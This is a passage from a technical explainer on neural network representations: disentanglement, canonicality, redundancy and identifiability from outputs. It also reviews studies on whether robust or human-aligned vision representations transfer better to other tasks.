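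The most concrete evidence of a practical benefit comes from *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the skull paper. In it, an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct another network's hidden activations. That network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activations easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Regular patterns compress well, so the second objective favours them. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this produced visibly more regular hidden patterns than ordinary training.

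In the next experiment, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned division modulo 97 from some of the possible problems. In a typical run with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. With the autoencoder added, the median run reached that accuracy in about a twelfth as many steps.

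This supports the idea that regular internal patterns help a network generalise sooner, but both versions eventually solved the unseen problems, and the count covers only the transformer's own training steps. Kumar and colleagues also want more than regularity. They warn that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for a wink.

For large language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that the model had separate mechanisms for adding different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged, or that more training had corrected each one separately.

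Outputs cannot show whether a representation is fractured if failures count as evidence of fracture but successes do not count against it. Studies of a model's internals are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many local rules, each tied to particular squares, where a person would apply a few general ones. This resembles fracture, but unlike in the skull example, there was no unified network to compare it with.

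### Separate factors in separate coordinates

The idea of keeping independent things apart is older than the skull experiment. For a vector $R(x)$ it goes by the name of disentanglement, and it has a strict definition. Suppose that $d$ factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$, such as lighting and fur length, generate each picture. In the strongest version that *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists, each coordinate of the representation is a rescaled copy of one factor:

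$$R(x)_j = a_j\, z_{\pi(j)},\qquad a_j\neq 0,$$

where $\pi$ is some reordering of the factors. A weaker version replaces the rescaling with any smooth invertible function of that one factor. Both versions exclude a coordinate that combines lighting with fur length.

Many researchers hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled data by making the coordinates statistically independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Let lighting $z_1$ and fur length $z_2$ be independent, each with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and define

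$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and have the same distributions as $z_1$ and $z_2$. Since we can recover $z_1$ and $z_2$ from them, a generator that takes $u_1$ and $u_2$ can produce exactly the same collection of pictures. We therefore cannot use unlabelled data, however much we have, to choose between the two pairs, even though changing $u_1$ alters both the lighting and the fur. The same problem arises with other continuous distributions, because we can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching.

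Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that more disentangled representations did not seem to let probes learn downstream tasks from fewer examples. This weakens the practical case for disentanglement that Bengio and colleagues made in their review, although some tasks outside the study might still benefit.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about how the data arise, a classifier with enough capacity recovers the factors that matter for its labels, though they may be linearly mixed. Giving each factor its own coordinate requires further conditions.

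### Defining good features by what they cause

Wang and Jordan take their extra assumptions from causal reasoning. Let $Y(Z=z)$ be the label a picture would have if someone changed the picture so that its feature $Z$ took the value $z$. They define non-spuriousness as the probability of sufficiency,

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(Z=z)=y \;\big|\; Z\neq z,\;Y\neq y\big).$$

To read the formula, take pictures that lack a dog's face and are not labelled "dog", add the face, and ask how often the label becomes "dog". Efficiency is the probability of necessity, which reverses the test:

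$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(Z\neq z)\neq y \;\big|\; Z=z,\;Y=y\big).$$

This time we start from dogs with faces, remove the face, and ask how often the label stops being "dog". A third quantity, PNS, is the probability that the label would respond in both directions. Nobody can observe the same picture both with and without the face, so Wang and Jordan prove a lower bound that uses only the average effects of adding and removing a feature:

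$$\mathrm{PNS}\;\ge\;P\big(Y=y\mid do(Z=z)\big)-P\big(Y=y\mid do(Z\neq z)\big).$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone deliberately changes a feature, rather than selecting pictures that already have it. Suppose people label 98% of pictures "dog" after someone adds a dog's face, and 10% after someone removes it, because some dogs are looking away. The bound is then 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Suppose also that 60% of the pictures that happen to contain grass show dogs, but the share of "dog" labels is 30% whether someone adds or removes grass. The bound for grass is then 0, even though grass and dogs are strongly correlated.

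The values depend on the collection of pictures. If most pictures without a visible dog's face still show a dog from behind, the face is no longer necessary for the label. Computing the bound from ordinary data also requires assumptions about how the pictures arose. Wang and Jordan turned the bound into a training method. In their experiments on images and text, it found non-spurious features better than standard methods did and improved predictions on data from a different distribution.

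Disentanglement here requires that the features in different coordinates do not cause one another, though they may be correlated. Under a further condition, the possible values of one feature do not depend on the value of another. For example, long-haired dogs may appear mostly in bright light, but every combination of fur and lighting can occur. On a scatter plot of two such features, the possible points fill a rectangle.

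This gives a test that needs no labels. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ each range from $-1$ to $1$, the possible pairs fill a square. The mixtures $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ fill a diamond, because when the first equals 2 the second has to be 0. Requiring the pairs to fill a rectangle therefore rules out this mixture, which requiring independence could not do in the Gaussian case. Some other mixtures still pass, because the stretching, rotating and unstretching described above can map the square onto itself. Wang and Jordan therefore need extra conditions to prove that their rule identifies the right features.

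### Do the coordinates mean anything?

Canonicality, the last item on the 2015 LessWrong list, is a weaker requirement than disentanglement. The coordinates need not match particular factors, but they should matter in some way, so that a random invertible linear transformation of the features makes the representation worse. Engstrom and colleagues relied on a similar property when they visualised single coordinates of a robust network.

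The most common probe cannot detect such a transformation. Write $h=R(x)$ and replace it with $h'=Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. A linear probe gives $h$ the score $w^\top h+b$. For the transformed features, take the weights $w'=A^{-\top}w$, meaning the transposed inverse of $A$ applied to $w$:

$$w'^\top h' + b = w^\top A^{-1}A\,h+b = w^\top h+b.$$

The same scoring rules are therefore available before and after the transformation. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is the same for both representations, on any downstream data. For example, suppose the features are lighting and fur length, $(\ell,f)$, and $A$ turns them into $(\ell+f,\,f)$. A probe for lighting then needs the weights $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$, which gives $\ell+f-f=\ell$. This may partly explain why disentanglement brought so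 little benefit downstream, at least where the probe was linear.

The argument fails once something makes certain weights more costly than others. If $A$ shrinks a coordinate to a hundredth of its size, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large to compensate, and a penalty on squared weights charges 10,000 times as much for it. Rotations leave the sum of squared weights unchanged, so this penalty misses them. But a rotation by 45 degrees turns the weights $(1,0)$ into $(0.71,\,0.71)$, whose absolute values add up to 1.41 instead of 1, so a penalty on absolute values can detect it. Other probes are sensitive in their own ways:

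| Probe | Rescaling single coordinates | Rotating the whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no penalty | No effect | No effect |
| Linear, penalty on squared weights | Can affect it | No effect |
| Linear, penalty on absolute weights | Can affect it | Can affect it |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the closest training example) | Can affect it | No effect |
| Decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time | No effect | Can affect it |

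A probe that uses spatial layout is also sensitive to rotation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling pixel positions is a kind of rotation. The shuffle leaves CKA, a popular similarity score, unchanged but destroys the layout that a convolutional layer needs.

Scale is likely to matter for the biologist. Because she has fewer pictures than coordinates, many linear probes will usually fit her labels perfectly, whether the representation is tidy or scrambled. Her training method picks one of them, and common methods favour small weights, so the choice depends on scale. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proves a related result, that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value to every representation with at least as many coordinates as there are examples. Ignoring scale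 also discards real information, because networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on which directions vary most.

The coordinates of trained networks seem to carry some meaning. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their neurons matched each other better than arbitrary directions did, and the match declined gradually as the researchers rotated one network's coordinates. This is plausibly because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' own axes. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether later layers could learn to undo a random rotation of an earlier one. It concluded that the choice of axes matters, though different choices can give the same accuracy.

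### Most of the neurons can go

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) took networks trained on ImageNet and compared linear probes fitted to a random subset of the last hidden layer with probes fitted to the whole layer. With a random 20% of a ResNet-50's neurons, accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, came within 5% of the full layer's. Results varied little between random draws, so the useful information was not concentrated in a few neurons. Nor does the result fit a layer in which each neuron holds its own indispensable factor, because deleting most of them at random would then ruin many tasks.

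Diffused redundancy is the largest share of neurons one can discard at random and still keep, on average, a chosen fraction of the full accuracy. A ResNet-50 could lose 90% of its neurons and still keep 90% of its full accuracy on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and on a task with 37 breeds of pet. To keep the same fraction, it could lose only half on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, and 20% on a task with 102 kinds of flower. About 205 of the 2,048 neurons were enough for CIFAR10, while the flower task needed about 1,640.

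Nanda and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s were more redundant than standard ones. They allowed adversarial changes of the same type and size as Engstrom and colleagues did, so robust training appears to spread information across neurons while making single neurons easier to visualise. Both can be true if many neurons respond to overlapping features. Such a representation is inefficient in Wang and Jordan's terms. The redundancy also resembles the duplicated mechanisms in the fractured skull, although deleting neurons cannot show whether a network has duplicated a concept or only copied a signal.

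Random subsets of $k$ neurons also did about as well as the $k$ directions along which the representation varies most, provided $k$ was large enough. For these tasks, it hardly matters which neurons a probe uses. This is evidence against a strong form of canonicality, in which each coordinate has a unique role, but it is compatible with the weaker preference for neuron axes in the comparison of differently initialised networks. The results on flowers are also a reason not to generalise from easy tasks. Nanda and colleagues found that dropping neurons can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, which average accuracy would hide.

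### What the outputs can establish

The skulls and the scrambled features both change a network's internal structure without changing its outputs. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a general rule for such cases. Sevetlidis splits a network into a representation $R$ and a head $c$, the final part that turns $R(x)$ into a prediction, so the predictor is $c\circ R$. Many pairs $(R,c)$ can produce the same predictor, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all permitted pairs that do so a fiber.

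A property $\mathcal{P}$ of the representation is determined by the predictor exactly when it takes the same value throughout every fiber. In symbols, for all permitted pairs,

$$c\circ R=\tilde c\circ\tilde R\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathcal{P}(R)=\mathcal{P}(\tilde R).$$

If the property is constant on each fiber, we can determine its value from the predictor by examining any pair in the predictor's fiber. If two pairs in one fiber have different values, we can't determine the value from the predictor, because both pairs produce it.

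Suppose each picture consists of an animal $U$ and the ground $V$, and the label depends only on the animal. One network has the representation $R_1=U$ and a head that classifies the animal. Another has $R_2=(U,V)$ and a head that classifies the animal and gives $V$ no weight. The two networks make the same prediction on every picture, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. But the biologist can answer her question about the ground exactly from $R_2$, whereas $R_1$ is useless to her because it is invariant to the ground.

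Real networks have room for information that doesn't affect their predictions. A ResNet-50's last layer computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 numbers, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the representation have no effect on any score. A probe could still use information stored along those directions.

Restricting which pairs of representation and head are allowed can make a property of the representation recoverable from the outputs. If the head never gives two different representations the same output, then any change to the input that leaves the predictions the same must also leave the representation the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a similar result for linear heads. Under conditions that rule out idle directions, two networks that give every input the same scores have last hidden layers that differ only by an invertible linear map. This can apply to language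 models, which often have tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or word fragments) but only a few thousand coordinates in the last hidden layer. When it does, the scores determine the lowest loss an unpenalised linear probe can reach on every downstream task, but not what any single coordinate means.

Test accuracy and risk (the expected loss on new data) are much weaker guides than the full predictor, because many different predictors share the same accuracy or the same risk. A property that varies within a fiber cannot be recovered from either. In a related theoretical argument about fracture, Thomas (2025) claims in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that training for predictive fit does not determine the internal description, and that descriptions which agree on all the observations can give different results when one of their parts is altered. He offers no experiments,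 but the two skulls behave this way.

Sevetlidis also compared trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pictured against water or land. He trained ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, with five methods and selected versions that matched ordinary training's performance on held-out data. The table gives averages over ten runs. The background probe uses the frozen representation to predict whether the background is water or land, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions the representation uses.

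| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Background probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Penalty for reacting to augmentations | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

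The networks' test accuracies are within 1.3 percentage points of each other, but their effective ranks differ by a factor of about 20. The networks are not in one fiber, because their predictions differ on some pictures, but you couldn't infer the differences in the last two columns from the first column alone.

The bottlenecks removed some information about the background, but there was no sign that this helped with birds in unusual surroundings. Accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower than with ordinary training, though the runs varied too much to tell whether the difference was real. Even the lowest background score, 82.1%, was far above the 50% expected from guessing, so none of the five methods produced a representation free of background information. A designer who wanted one would have to fit the background probe to find this out.

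## Do representations closer to human perception do better on other tasks?

Engstrom and colleagues found that robust networks have more human-looking representations, but they fitted no probes to new tasks. A year later, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) fitted those probes. They had reasons to expect robust networks to do either better or worse. Earlier studies had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, and robust training lowers that accuracy. But the reconstructions of unfamiliar classes had suggested that robust representations keep more of what a new task needs.

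### Robust networks on twelve datasets

The team trained four ResNets of different depths and widths on ImageNet, both normally and adversarially, with limits $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 5 on the $\ell_2$ length of the adversarial change. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes on twelve other image collections. In a second experiment they fine-tuned the networks, adjusting all the weights for the new task. For each collection they chose the best architecture and $\varepsilon$ in one set of runs and measured accuracy in ten new runs, so that the robust networks would not score higher merely because more of them were tried.

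| Collection | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
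| Birds (Birdsnap) | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

With frozen features, the robust networks did better in every comparison, though by less than a quarter of a point on flowers, pets and textures. Fine-tuning shrank the gaps, presumably because it can repair some of a representation's faults. Robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in a photograph or trace their outlines, but for these tasks the team compared the best of several robust ResNet-50s with a single standard one.

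The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters a great deal. These are the frozen-feature results for the ResNet-50 alone, together with its accuracy on ImageNet itself:

| Collection | Standard | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 39.3% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 49.2% | 45.4% | 37.1% |
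| Pets | 90.9% | 91.1% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| Textures | 68.1% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 59.6% |

Engstrom and colleagues used a limit of 3 for their recognisable reconstructions. At that limit, the robust ResNet-50 did worse than the standard one on nine of the twelve collections, all except aircraft and the two CIFARs. So the networks that gave the most striking evidence of human-like features usually don't transfer best. Outside the CIFARs, the best limits were usually at least ten times smaller. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a photograph moves each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level, and it isn't obvious that resisting such small changes brings a representation much closer to human perception.

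Some of the gains in the first table are also hard to attribute to robustness. On food, the ResNet-50 improved only from 65.5% to 66.0% at its best limit, while a version four times as wide improved from 65.0% to 69.3% at the smallest limit, 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the same limit raised the wide network's accuracy by ten points but changed the other three networks' accuracy by less than three points. These results are consistent with Salman and colleagues' report that extra width helps robust networks but not standard ones. However, a limit of 0.01 barely changes the training objective, so some other difference between the two training runs may be partly responsible.

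Their explanation for why the best $\varepsilon$ varies is more convincing. If classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount $\delta$, a robust network will probably struggle to tell them apart when $\delta<\varepsilon$, just as it would struggle to detect a tiny decimal point. Tasks that depend on fine detail should therefore need a small $\varepsilon$, while coarse tasks should tolerate a large one.

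CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the team enlarged them to fit the networks, so they contain no fine detail. To test this explanation, the team shrank the pictures in every dataset to that size and enlarged them again. Large limits then improved accuracy on almost every dataset. A limit of 3 had lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 8 points on ordinary pictures of pets, but it raised accuracy from 54.0% to 69.4% on the blurred ones. The team acknowledges that resolution is a crude measure of the detail a task needs.

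ImageNet accuracy still matters for transfer. Among six other architectures, all trained at a fixed limit, the more accurate ones also did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. Robust training therefore seems to both help and harm transfer, and the balance depends on the task. Human-like invariances also differ in how much they help. Networks trained on images with altered textures, so that they rely less on texture, transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every dataset compared.

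Studies at the time disagreed. Salman and colleagues cite an earlier study of robust transfer in which standard networks had better ordinary accuracy on the new task, and a concurrent study that agreed with their own findings.

### Training on people's judgements

Adversarial training uses human perception only indirectly, through the designer's guess about which changes people ignore. A more direct method is to ask people which pictures look alike and train the network to agree. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, using NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. Each triplet has a reference picture $x$ and two variations, $\tilde x_0$ and $\tilde x_1$. All three show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. People chose the variation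 that looked more like the reference, and only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed were included.

The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their representations:

$$d(x,\tilde x)=1-\frac{R(x)\cdot R(\tilde x)}{\|R(x)\|\,\|R(\tilde x)\|}.$$

Let $\bar y$ be $1$ if people chose $\tilde x_1$ and $-1$ if they chose $\tilde x_0$. The loss for one triplet is

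$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\; m-\bar y\,[\,d(x,\tilde x_0)-d(x,\tilde x_1)\,]\big),\qquad m=0.05.$$

Suppose people chose $\tilde x_1$, and the network's distances are 0.30 to $\tilde x_0$ and 0.28 to $\tilde x_1$. The network also places $\tilde x_1$ closer, but only by 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the distances further apart. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.05.

The networks were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute one vector for each patch and one for the whole picture. The whole-picture vector usually serves as $R(x)$. DINO and DINOv2 were trained on pictures without labels, CLIP and OpenCLIP on pictures with captions, and SynCLR on generated pictures. A sixth representation combined those of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. The team adjusted each network with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and compared the result with the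 original.

| Task | How the task uses the representation | Comparisons that improved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Nearest neighbours | 35 of 36 | CLIP's average error on one dataset fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81 |
| Finding a garment in a shop's photographs | Nearest neighbours | 18 of 18 | The joint representation's first result was right 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5% |
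| Marking which object each pixel belongs to | Linear probe on patches | 16 of 20 | DINO labelled 60.2% of pixels correctly on one dataset, up from 54.8% |
| Estimating depth | Linear probe on patches | 27 of 36 | DINO's error on one dataset fell from 4.90 to 4.79 |
| Naming what a natural picture shows | Linear probe | 7 of 42 | OpenCLIP's accuracy on pets fell from 90.4% to 83.7% |

These counts overstate the independent evidence. For depth, the 36 comparisons come from two networks on three tests, each scored in six ways. DINO improved on 17 of its 18 depth scores and the newer DINOv2 on only 10 of 18. DINOv2 also had all four losses on the pixel-labelling task, all on datasets that had contributed to its original training. Sundaram and colleagues point out that any further training may move a network away from data it already handles well.

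The patch results are a little surprising, because people judged whole pictures. For these tasks, the team changed the training slightly. They joined the whole-picture vector to the average of the patch vectors and applied the same loss to the result, so the judgements of whole pictures also affected the patch vectors.

Garment retrieval is a more natural task to benefit, because training on NIGHTS adjusts the same quantity that the system uses for ranking. It ranks 21,438 shop photographs by the cosine of the angle between their representations and that of a customer's photograph. Another retrieval test used OpenFlamingo, a model that processes both images and text. OpenFlamingo classified each new picture after receiving, as examples, the three labelled pictures with the nearest representations. Examples chosen using the adjusted networks led to higher accuracy on four varied collections,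 including eye scans and video game scenes. IDEFICS2, a second model of the same kind, gave similar results.

### Losses on names and a puzzle about counting

Excluding photographs of house numbers, accuracy on natural pictures fell in 34 of 36 comparisons. Accuracy on flowers fell for all six representations, by 1.8 to 3.5 points. DINOv2 dropped from 95.9% to 89.7% on pets, and DINO from 78.7% to 72.6% on textures. Five of the seven improvements were on house numbers, where SynCLR rose from 56.2% to 70.9%. SynCLR lost accuracy on every other collection of natural pictures even though it had originally learned from generated pictures, so the synthetic look of the NIGHTS pictures is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses.

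The counting results conflict. The gains in the table come from a nearest-neighbour method, but when Sundaram and colleagues fitted linear probes to Clevr-Count, one of the same counting datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six representations. For DINOv2, the average nearest-neighbour error fell from 1.18 to 0.84 objects, but the linear probe's accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 83.6%.

They suggest that the two tests disagree because they are scored differently. When the answer is three, accuracy treats guesses of four and nine as equally wrong, whereas average error penalises four less. The choice of probe could also explain the disagreement. A nearest-neighbour method gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the representation. If training on NIGHTS makes the number of objects a larger part of the distance between pictures, the neighbours will match better on number. A linear probe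 can learn to amplify a faint signal, so it gains little from this change and still does worse if training has blurred other information. The tests differ in both scoring and probe, so they can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the gain in counting means that one kind of probe can read the number of objects more easily.

The team also tested whether any extra training on triplets would have helped as much. They repeated the procedure with triplets from three other sources, using 13,900 triplets as they had with NIGHTS. BAPPS contains small patches with distortions such as blur or compression artefacts, and people chose the patch closer to the original. THINGS contains photographs of different objects, such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and people chose the odd one out. For the third set, the team drew two pictures from one ImageNet class and one from another,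 so it needed no human judgements.

NIGHTS helped most with counting and garment retrieval, while BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference and THINGS made the results worse overall. NIGHTS was also the best of the four sources for marking objects and estimating depth. All four sources lowered DINO's accuracy on a sample of classification tasks, except that NIGHTS improved its recognition of an object's pose.

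Sundaram and colleagues attribute this to the judgements' level of abstraction. BAPPS judgements concern low-level properties such as sharpness, and THINGS judgements concern high-level ones such as being an animal. NIGHTS judgements concern mid-level properties such as pose, colour and number, which counting and retrieval also need. The same idea explains the losses on pets and flowers. Two dogs of different breeds look alike in the same pose, so a representation aligned with such judgements may place them close together, while identifying the breed requires keeping them apart.

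More training on the judgements did not always help either. Garment retrieval improved quickly, then began to decline after about 1,000 training steps, although it stayed above the original network's level.

### Gains from the judgements that did harm

A second project that used THINGS got much better results. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, argue that networks capture similarities within a narrow category, such as dogs, better than broader relations between categories. One network they examined placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits, apparently because of shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Their method, AligNet, aims to add these broader relations while preserving the structure the networks already capture.

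AligNet first builds a teacher from a large existing network, SigLIP. The teacher's representation is $x'=Wx+b$, where $x$ is SigLIP's representation and people's answers on THINGS determine $W$ and $b$. A penalty keeps $W$ close to a uniform rescaling, which would leave every picture's nearest neighbours unchanged. The transformation raised agreement with people on odd-one-out questions from 44.2% to 61.7%. Because people disagree with each other, the best possible score is about 66.7%.

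The teacher then labels new material. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's representation and formed ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, let $S_{ij}$ be the dot product of two representations. The probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}},$$

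where $\tau$ controls how decisive the probabilities are. A student network learns to match all three of the teacher's probabilities, so it also learns how close the decision was. For the aeroplane, the elephant and the football, where no answer is clearly right, this is much more informative than a single choice. The student's objective also includes a penalty for moving away from its original weights $\theta^*$:

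$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\theta^*-\theta\|_2^2.$$

The team collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 participants to compare the students with people. On triplets from three broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time, while the students agreed 66% to 69% of the time. The students also generally agreed with people more than the original networks did on triplets from a single category, but the improvement was smaller.

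The students also did better on other tasks. In one-shot classification, where a probe is trained on one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. DINOv2's one-shot accuracy on pets rose to 2.7 times its original level. All the students improved on four datasets whose training and test pictures come from different subgroups of the same classes. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

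Both projects started from THINGS and both adjusted DINOv2 and similar networks, so the difference in results probably lies in the method or the tests. They differ in several ways at once:

| | THINGS comparison by Sundaram and colleagues | AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training material | 13,900 human choices | Ten million labelled triplets, from a teacher fitted to a collection of 4.7 million human choices |
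| What the network must match | Which pair people chose | The probability of each of the three pairs |
| Pictures | THINGS photographs | ImageNet photographs |
| Penalty for leaving the original weights | None | Yes |
| Main tests | Counting, retrieval, marking objects, depth | Classification from one example, unfamiliar subgroups, misleading photographs |

The penalty may well be the decisive difference. Sundaram and colleagues cite earlier research, also led by Muttenthaler, which found that naive training on human judgements distorted representations and that strong regularisation was needed to keep them useful. The decline in garment retrieval after 1,000 steps also fits this explanation.

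The number of labels may matter just as much. A probe with one labelled picture per class must rely on the distances in the representation, so it benefits when those distances follow meaningful categories. A probe with many labelled pictures can learn which directions are useful, and its accuracy suffers more if the representation has blurred a distinction. This may be why DINOv2 became better at recognising pets from one example after AligNet, but worse with a full training set after NIGHTS. These two results alone can't confirm this, because both the judgements and the number of labels changed.

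AligNet's students also learn from SigLIP, a network that is larger than most of them and was trained on far more images than some of them. Part of their improvement could therefore come from copying SigLIP, and comparing each student with its original version does not separate this from the effect of the human judgements.

### A U-shaped relation

Instead of adjusting networks, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 existing ones. They began with a theoretical argument about a teacher, Alice, who describes a new object to a student, Bob. She may only answer questions of the form "is it closer to a dog than to a fish?", and each answer carries at most one bit. Bob interprets the answers in his own representation. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of such questions on which their representations disagree. Bob then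 receives Alice's message as if over a noisy line that flips each bit with probability $\epsilon$. The information that gets through per answer is

$$C(\epsilon)=1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon).$$

The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to $1/C(\epsilon)$. With no disagreement, $C=1$. At 10% disagreement, $C$ is about 0.53, so Bob needs 1.9 times as many answers, and at 30% he needs 8.4 times as many. At 50% he learns nothing from the answers. Above 50% he needs fewer answers again, because a line that flips 90% of the bits is as useful as one that flips 10%, provided Bob knows to reverse them. Learning from few examples should therefore be easiest when alignment is very high or very low.

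The test used over 425,000 similarity judgements that 1,200 people made about six sets of photographs. A network's alignment was the correlation between its similarities and people's. The researchers then fitted probes on CIFAR-100 using 1 to 80 labelled pictures per class. The best-aligned networks did best at every number of examples, and the worst-aligned ones did better than those in the middle. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested the networks on unusual pictures of ImageNet classes. Each row of the table gives the average accuracy of five networks.

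| Alignment with people | Misleading photographs | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Closest to the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

Groups of five are small, and these averages don't account for the networks' differing accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. After correction for that accuracy, the correlation between accuracy on these sets and the squared distance from average alignment was only 0.17 to 0.24. The relation was stronger for learning from one example per class, where alignment predicted about 20% of the variation between networks. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which don't resemble the photographs people judged.

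The theory explains the left side of the U less well than the right. It puts the low point at 50% disagreement, so low alignment helps only if a network disagrees with people on most questions. In the data, the centre of the U is the average alignment of the 491 networks, which need not be near 50%. Real disagreements are also unlikely to be random flips. For example, a network might disagree with people about backgrounds but agree about shapes, and then the harm would depend on the task.

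Some poorly aligned networks may do well simply because good design or training can produce a useful representation that is unlike a human one. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that every network in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. They conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. That seems a fair reading, although a comparison of existing networks can't show that alignment causes the benefits.

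### When higher accuracy means lower alignment

A more recent study, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. The researchers took networks from a public collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers that differ in size and training. For each network, they measured how far a distortion such as noise or blur moves a picture's representation, and compared this with how bad the distortion looks to people. They used 25 original pictures, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths.

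Larger networks agreed less with people, as did networks trained on the same pictures more times or with stronger augmentation or regularisation. Increasing the number of different training pictures from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of viewings stayed the same. Most of the changes that lowered agreement are ones developers make to raise accuracy, and networks that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately did agree less with people.

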